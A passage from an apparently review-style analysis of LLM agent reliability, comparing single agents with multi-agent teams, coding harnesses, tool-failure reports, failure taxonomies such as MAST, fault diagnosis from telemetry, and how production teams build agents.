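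Averaged over tasks, teams with any kind of coordination failed about as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the overall ratio of team failures to single-agent failures at about 1.1 to 1.3, but their average success rates give 1.18 for the independent team and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the three coordinated designs. On crafting, the independent team failed nearly twice as often as one agent. On financial analysis, the centralized team failed over 40% less often than one agent.

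Trace-level amplification is 17.2 for Independent, 7.8 for Decentralized, 5.1 for Hybrid and 4.4 for Centralized. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens in execution traces and describe it as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause. It can't be a ratio of failure rates, because the single agent fails 53.4% of the time and even a team that failed every run would have a ratio of only 1.87.

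Readers often mistake the larger numbers for failure ratios. For instance, He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, write that uncoordinated teams can amplify errors up to 17 times, and credit the finding to a different study. Kim and colleagues encourage this misreading by writing that individual errors cascade to the final output in independent systems, but their own count of factual errors rose by only 4.6% in those systems.

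It is also odd that Independent has the highest value, because its agents never coordinate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for it in a separate classification of errors.

### What the regression can support

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a system's success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools, the single agent's score on the benchmark, and several coordination measures. In cross-validation, it explained about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fit (R² = 0.373).

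Trace-level amplification contributes little to this. Neither its own coefficient (p = 0.658) nor the coefficient for its interaction with the number of tools (0.022, p = 0.332) is distinguishable from zero. In an earlier version with 180 configurations and four benchmarks, the interaction coefficient was −0.097 (p = 0.007), which Kim and colleagues took as evidence that errors spread more when an agent has many tools, but adding two benchmarks reversed its sign.

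Designs with high trace-level amplification did worse on benchmarks where a single agent already scored well. This related result held up better than the previous one, as it remains significant when the standard errors allow for clustering by benchmark (p = 0.030). However, it isn't among the three effects that remain significant after correcting for testing 19 coefficients.

Another problem with the equation is that it is fitted to only five designs. Each coordination measure has one value per design, which Kim and colleagues apply to every model and benchmark. Seven of the 19 terms depend only on these values, which include the number of agents. Five designs can separate at most four such effects, so the data can't show whether amplification, missing messages or something else about the Independent design lowers its score.

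Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that adding agents rarely helps once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. They tested this rule on the software and command-line tasks, where it was right for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark. The published success rates give the same count if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams each time.

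That comparison makes half of the test easy to pass. In nine of the pairs the single agent scored below 45%, and the best team beat it every time. But if all five designs were equally good, with a true success rate of 25% on 20 tasks, the best of four teams would still beat the single agent about three times in four by luck. The seven pairs at or above 45% are better evidence, because choosing the best team makes the rule harder to confirm there. In six of them, no team beat the single agent, though even these results could partly reflect single agents that scored high by chance.

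Teams can still help stronger models, though the rule is also easy to misread as implying otherwise. Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on the web research tasks, and the best team beat the single agent with each: 48% to 45% with GPT-5.2, 50% to 36% with Gemini 3 Pro, and 48% to 34% with Gemini 3 Flash. The equation correctly predicts the best design for 87% of held-out configurations in the main data, but it wrongly predicted Hybrid for all three newer models.

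The team now describes its findings more modestly. In January 2026, its summary for the public, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), presented "the first quantitative scaling principles" for agent systems. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the 45% threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which seems about right.

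### Mistakes that act like faults

The study included no stressed runs, so it can't show how much adding agents reduces reliability. It does show what happens to mistakes that the agents make themselves. If Bob's search agent misreads a fare and passes on the wrong figure, the booking agent faces the same problem as if a tool had returned the wrong fare without an error message.

Kim and colleagues classified the errors in the traces, with these frequencies in per cent:

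| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out something established earlier | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Accumulated calculation error | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Misunderstanding between agents | – | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Agents that check one another's work seem to catch many ordinary mistakes, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' experiments on faulty agents. More elaborate coordination doesn't necessarily catch more of them. In Hybrid, misunderstandings between agents rose to 12.4% and calculation errors to 26.4%, above the baseline.

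Catching mistakes didn't lead to more completed tasks overall. The centralized team failed in 53.7% of runs and the single agent in 53.4%. Dividing up the work probably hurt the team's results about as much as the checking helped them, as it clearly did on the crafting tasks.

External faults could shift this comparison against a team, because its extra turns expose it to more of them. Suppose that every turn includes one tool call, that 17.5% of calls have a fault, and that agents recover from 80% of faults. A single agent taking 7.2 turns would then keep about 77% of the successes it would have without faults, and a centralized team taking 27.7 turns would keep about 37%. On financial analysis, the team's success rate would drop from 63% to about 24%, and the single agent's from 35% to 27%. The team would need to recover from about 84% of faults to stay ahead.

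This is close to a worst case, because many of a team's turns are conversation that involves no tool, and one agent's search can make up for another's failed search. The turn counts are also averages over several benchmarks. Still, the team with the largest advantage in the study could lose that advantage on a bad network, and the clean runs would not show this.

### Equal budgets for thinking

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled one resource, the number of tokens a model could use for intermediate reasoning. The questions required linking several facts, and the models answered without tools. A single agent got the whole budget in one call, while in each of five team designs several workers shared it. In the sequential design, for example, a planner split the question into steps, a worker handled each step and an aggregator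 wrote the answer.

With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, while the teams averaged between 31.0% and 38.0%. Tran and Kiela report that at every budget except the smallest, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best. They count two systems as tied if their 95% intervals overlap, which is a lenient test. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in two of the teams.

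At the smallest budget (100 tokens), the sequential team led the single agent by 36.4% to 29.0%. Most of that lead comes from the Gemini models, which don't keep closely to the requested budget. A team makes several calls, so it can get more thinking out of the same nominal budget, and nominally equal budgets again favoured the teams in practice. With the two open models alone, the lead shrinks to about 2 points, and with 500 tokens the single agent is 3 points ahead.

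Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument for the single agent. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team writes on the basis of $C$. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The message "AA-500, 300" can't reveal more about the cheapest flight than the list it came from. An agent with the full list could also write that message for itself and then decide as the second agent would, so its lowest achievable error rate is at least as good.

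The argument depends on two conditions. First, the single agent must use its context perfectly, but Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment suggests that real agents get worse as the context fills up. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict that teams become competitive when it happens. Second, the messages must contain nothing from outside $C$. Agents that call tools break this condition. If Bob's booking agent runs its own search, it learns something that was never in the first agent's context, and the inequality no longer determines which design is better.

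The second condition may explain why the two studies disagree about teams. Tran and Kiela's workers could only reason about the same question, while Kim and colleagues' financial analysts could each fetch different documents. This difference doesn't explain why a single agent with the same budget couldn't fetch those documents too, so unequal budgets remain a plausible reason for part of the teams' gain.

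### A hundred lines of code on software tasks

Researchers were calling for simple baselines before either study. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued that benchmarks that rewarded accuracy and ignored cost had led to needlessly complex agents. Software tasks are now a good way to test whether that complexity is needed, because developers can run the same model in a very small harness and a large one.

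The small one is usually mini-SWE-agent. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, it consists of roughly 100 lines, with one loop, one prompt template and one tool. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists its results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, beside those that vendors report for their own harnesses:

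| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Vendor's harness | Gap in points | Vendor's failures ÷ mini-SWE-agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 0.92 |

The gap in points shrinks as the models improve, but this may not mean that better models need less code around them. The larger harness removed almost the same share of failures for both Claude models, as the last column shows, and the gap between harnesses shrank only because the better model had fewer failures left to remove. The Gemini figure does fit the idea, but it comes from a different company with a different harness. Vendors may also choose favourable settings for their own tests.

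*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares harnesses more directly. Three models attempted 642 coding tasks with mini-SWE-agent and with two other coding agents, Pi and OpenCode, and every task had the same 50-minute limit. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

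The 100-line agent came within 2 points of the best result for every model. The two stronger models scored near the ceiling with every harness, which left little room for a difference. With Inkling, the best and worst harnesses were 7.5 points apart, well beyond chance, but the worst was Pi, not the minimal agent. So the choice of harness can matter, but a simple one isn't necessarily a handicap.

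Comparisons of whole harnesses can't show which component helps. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), another study of source code, warns that benchmark scores mix the effect of the architecture with those of the model, the prompts and settings such as cost limits. It cites an experiment on one component, in which prompting a minimal agent to write more tests or none changed success rates by at most 2.6 points. That experiment varied only the prompt. A harness whose code runs the tests and rejects a failing patch might have a larger effect, because the model can't skip the check.

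Adding a second coding agent seems worse than adding code. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, computer scientist Diyi Yang said that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability" when they share work in pairs. Kim and colleagues' agent teams lost much less on software repairs, 2 to 15%. Yang's figure may be higher because two agents editing one program have to keep track of each other's changes.

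All these coding scores come from clean runs. *Harness Engineering* argues that production systems differ from the 100-line agent mainly in safety, recovery, cost control and ease of extension, not in how many tasks they complete. A benchmark without faults doesn't measure the benefit of recovery code. Xu's recovery code, for example, improved success only when replies went missing.

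## Failure records from repositories, execution traces and deployed agents

In a fault-injection experiment, the researcher decides what breaks. Bug reports, recorded runs and interviews with developers give some idea of what breaks in ordinary use and which parts of an agent are usually involved.

### Tool failures that developers report

Iannillo and colleagues searched 1,774 repositories of MCP tool servers to set the mix of faults for their injector. They found the repositories through two public registries in September 2025 and collected up to 200 recent issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) from each. Filtering left 57,240 discussion threads, which GPT-4o classified by type of failure and persistence.

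About three quarters of the threads, 42,411, didn't describe a failure. Iannillo and colleagues also set aside failures whose type or persistence was unclear, which left 13,824:

| What the tool does | Share of failures | Permanent, within this type |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an error message | 71.2% | 92% |
| Returns wrong content in a valid format | 13.7% | 92% |
| Never answers | 8.2% | 85% |
| Returns the wrong type of data | 4.0% | 91% |
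| Answers late | 1.5% | 75% |
| Returns content with a small mistake | 1.4% | 92% |

Overall, 91.3% of the failures were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. Taken at face value, these figures mean that calling the same tool again could help with fewer than one failure in eleven. Switching tools could help with many of the permanent failures, because a bug report usually concerns one server's code, although switching almost never helped in Iannillo and colleagues' experiment. Waiting makes more sense when a reply is late or missing, because a smaller share of those failures is permanent.

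Retrying without a limit can also cause failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes *Token Budgets*, a catalogue of 63 incidents with deployed agents that includes runaway loops and unbounded retries. The catalogue is about overspending, so it can't show how common such incidents are.

Bug reports favour faults that people can reproduce, and the bias could be large. If developers were 100 times as likely to report a permanent or intermittent fault as a transient one, the 104 transient reports would represent as many incidents as 10,400 of the others, and transient faults would make up 43% of all incidents instead of 0.75%. Counting reports also understates the effect of permanent bugs, because one report may represent thousands of failed calls, while a transient fault spoils only one.

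Iannillo and colleagues call their mix a stress profile for this reason, but they also consider it in line with an older study of 520 software faults from NASA space missions, 61.4% of which were reliably reproducible. Yet a retry might help with the other 39% of those faults, more than four times the share in the bug reports.

The classification is another source of uncertainty. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads, with a third settling disagreements. The reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for persistence. But the sample had at most five threads from each combination of type and persistence, so it included only five of the 42,411 threads that the model had classified as non-failures. Five threads are too few to rule out that the model missed a transient fault in 2% of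 those threads, which would raise the number of transient reports from 104 to about 950.

About a fifth of the reported failures were silent. The true share may be higher, because a user who never notices a wrong fare won't report it.

### Failures in multi-agent systems

Agents can also go wrong when their tools work, and bug reports about tools don't cover those failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for them in execution traces, the step-by-step records of runs, from seven multi-agent systems. Annotators read 150 traces, named the failures they found and refined the definitions until people applying them independently largely agreed (kappa 0.88). A language model then labelled more than 1,600 traces using the finished list, called MAST, and agreed reasonably well with the human annotators (kappa 0.77).

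MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on the modes' definitions. A "no" means the same failure could happen to one agent working alone for a user.

| Group | Failure mode | Share | Needs another agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task instructions | 11.8% | no |
| | Steps outside its role | 1.5% | yes |
| | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% | no |
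| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | no |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | no |
| Between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | no |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | no |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | no |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% | yes |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | yes |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | no |
| Verification | Stops too early | 6.2% | no |
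| | Doesn't check, or checks only partly | 8.2% | no |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | no |

The groups account for about 44%, 32% and 24% of the failures found. These percentages don't give the chance that a run will contain a particular failure. An earlier count on just over 200 traces put 37% in the second group, so the shares depend on which traces the researchers collect.

Only two of the six failure modes that Cemri and colleagues group as "inter-agent misalignment" need a second agent. Those two make up less than 3% of all failures, while the whole group makes up about a third. Counting cases where agents step outside their roles brings the total to about 4%. The largest mode in the group, acting against one's own reasoning, could affect Bob's plain loop just as easily. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a more general list of agent failures, includes loops, stopping too early and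 failing to stop, and doesn't tie them to teams.

The 4% is a minimum for the share of failures due to having several agents, because teams might also repeat steps more often than single agents do, for example when one agent doesn't know that another has already searched. Testing this would require a comparison with a single agent using the same model and tools on the same tasks, which MAST doesn't include. The seven systems also worked on different kinds of task, so comparing them wouldn't separate the effect of their design from the difficulty of their tasks.

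MAST may also miss failures that arise between agents that are more independent of each other. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in each system used to build MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. It studies agents that keep their own private information, as Bob's agent and an airline's agent would. Some of the failures it lists, such as an agent never discovering that another has the capability it needs, have no counterpart in MAST.

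Finding a failure in a trace doesn't prove that it ruined the run. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to successful as well as failed runs of an agent that investigates problems. Incorrect checking had the largest gap between the two for every model:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect checking | Successful runs with incorrect checking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
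| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

With GPT-OSS-120B, the same mistake appeared in 94% of the failed runs and half of the successful ones. Someone who read only the failed runs would probably overestimate how much a better checker would help.

### Which parts break

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 closed issues and accepted code changes that dealt with faults in 40 widely used Python projects for building or running agents. They analysed a random sample of 385 by hand and identified 34 types of fault, spread across the parts of the software responsible for reasoning, orchestration, tool use and the runtime environment.

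The two most common root causes accounted for about half of the faults and had little to do with bad reasoning. In 28.0% of cases, one part produced data in a form that the next part couldn't accept, as when a model writes a fare as "300 pounds" and the booking code expects a number. In another 21.9%, a library or service that the agent relied on had changed. A planner, a memory or a second agent usually adds another interface between parts, and often another library, so both problems can occur in more places.

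Fault counts don't give a failure rate for any component. If 20 faults involved memory and 10 involved planning, memory could still be more reliable, because many more projects might use it. Calculating a rate would require the number of runs with each component, which a bug tracker doesn't record.

The sample also covers the building blocks of agents better than finished agents. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks and only 37 from applications, and many of the framework bugs may never have reached a user. Shah and colleagues removed reports that nobody could reproduce, which is sensible when looking for root causes but also excludes many transient faults. Of the 145 developers they surveyed, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had encountered. Some suggested giving more attention to coordination between agents, so the list may understate coordination problems.

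Agents stuck in a loop often had a badly written stopping condition, and failed logins often came from code that didn't renew an expired credential. A reflection step would add model calls without fixing either fault, because these faults are in the harness and the model can't fix the harness by criticising its own answer.

Rules for counting failures can also hide the benefits of recovery. *Aegis* (2025) analysed 142 failed traces and attributed each to the first subtask that went wrong. This helps find the original mistake when later ones follow from it, but it leaves out errors that the agent corrected before they affected the result. If an agent misspells a tool name, reads the error message and tries again, the mistake isn't counted. A replanner that rescues nine runs and ruins a tenth would therefore appear in such a collection only as the cause of one failure.

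### Finding the broken part

An added component can also make repairs take longer. For a service that alternates between working and being down,

$$\text{share of time working} = \frac{\text{time between failures}}{\text{time between failures} + \text{repair time}}.$$

Suppose a plain loop runs for 100 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair, so it works 99.0% of the time. If a new component doubles the time between failures to 200 hours but repairs now take four hours, the agent works 98.0% of the time, and its downtime roughly doubles.

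A failed outcome may not be enough to show what needs repair. *ProbeAgent* (2026) notes that the same failed outcome can have different causes that need different fixes. If Bob has no seat, the search may have returned bad data, a message may have gone to the wrong agent, or a checker may have rejected a good booking.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can make this diagnosis from telemetry, the automatic record of each step's timing, status, input and output. They used five systems, each with three to five agents and four to nine tools, that did jobs such as writing database queries and evaluating job candidates. They ran each system on five inputs, repeating each input once without a fault and once with each of ten injected faults, which produced 275 traces. They then removed any sign of the injection and asked five models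 to name the fault and the affected component.

The models' first guess at the fault was right in 13.6% to 24.8% of the faulty runs, while random guessing would be right in about 9%. They identified the right component in 20% to 31% of cases and got both the fault and the component right in 8% to 22%. DeepSeek-v4-pro scored highest of the five models on each measure. The next table shows how often the correct fault was among its top three guesses.

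| Fault | Found, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 |
| Message to another agent times out | 23 |
| Slow tool | 11 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 10 |
| Slow reply from another agent | 7 |
| Altered tool output | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | 3 |
| Repeated identical calls | 2 |
| Safety check wrongly lets a request through | 1 |
| Oversized response fills the context | 0 |

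The two faults with error messages account for 47 of the 85 correct diagnoses. On the other eight faults, the model succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 27% for picking three of the eleven possible answers at random. It often missed faults that looked like normal operation, such as a safety check that recorded a pass when it should have blocked the request.

Some of these faults should be easy to find without a language model. A few lines of monitoring code could flag a tool that takes an extra 15 seconds or a call that appears at least three times with identical inputs, but Zhang and colleagues left such rules for later work. The scores are therefore low partly because general-purpose models had to search long records without special training. Half of the full traces exceeded about 108,000 tokens, and the longest was close to 640,000, so most of the tests used a condensed version.

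Giving a model a normal run of the same task for comparison helped it identify some faults. For Qwen3-14B, detection of oversized responses rose by 55 points and detection of slow tools by 35. The normal run didn't help with the safety check, and altered output became slightly harder to identify. A developer may also have no fault-free run of the same request.

All five systems have several agents, so the study can't show how much easier it would be to diagnose a plain loop. A loop has fewer places where a fault can start, but it can also produce a long trace. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure repair time. An engineer might lose two minutes or a whole day to a wrong first guess, depending on how quickly a test rules it out.

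### What teams put into production

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 about how they build agents that real people use. The main survey results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot, though many answered only some of the questions. Pan also worked on MAST.

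Of the deployed agents, 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run for fewer than five. At 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, developers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. An agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each task but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, in a sandbox where automated tests checked the results.

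The teams said they chose fixed workflows to keep control and let experts check the work. They limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the model's planning was unpredictable and long runs took too long. Seventeen of the 20 had written their own agent code instead of using a framework. They wanted code that fitted their internal systems, considered the basic loop easy to write, or worked at companies that prohibit certain external libraries. Two teams had started with a framework such as CrewAI and replaced it before going into production. Frameworks were more popular in the survey, where 61% of those who answered the question used one.

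Some of these agents have many parts. Some of the fixed workflows had more than 20 subtasks, and half of the interviewed teams combined several models. Some teams kept an old model running beside a new one because the upgrade had broken part of the workflow. The teams mainly restricted the model's freedom to decide what happens next. A fixed workflow is a plan that a developer wrote and tested beforehand, so there is no planning call that could fail during Bob's booking.

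Among survey respondents who answered the question, 74% also relied on people to evaluate results. In some systems, the agent only suggests an action, which an engineer must approve. Human review can catch a plausible wrong answer that a model would accept, but it takes staff time. It is easier when users can wait, and 66% of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond.

The interviews are good evidence of why teams made their choices, but they don't show that the choices worked. Pan and colleagues found most of the teams through professional networks and studied only agents that had reached users or a pilot. If fixed workflows failed just as often as complex designs before launch, those failures would be missing from the sample. At the time, teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and newer models may need human help less often. Pan and colleagues advise against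 treating their percentages as fixed estimates.

A company's own logs can be just as misleading if it gives its hardest jobs to its most complex agent. Suppose a travel agency sends simple bookings to a plain loop, which succeeds 90% of the time, and complicated trips to a team of agents, which succeeds 60% of the time. The team looks 30 percentage points worse. But if the loop would have completed only 40% of the complicated trips, the team is 20 points better on those trips. The agency could measure the loop's success rate on complicated trips by sending it a random share of them, with a person checking each booking before it becomes final.
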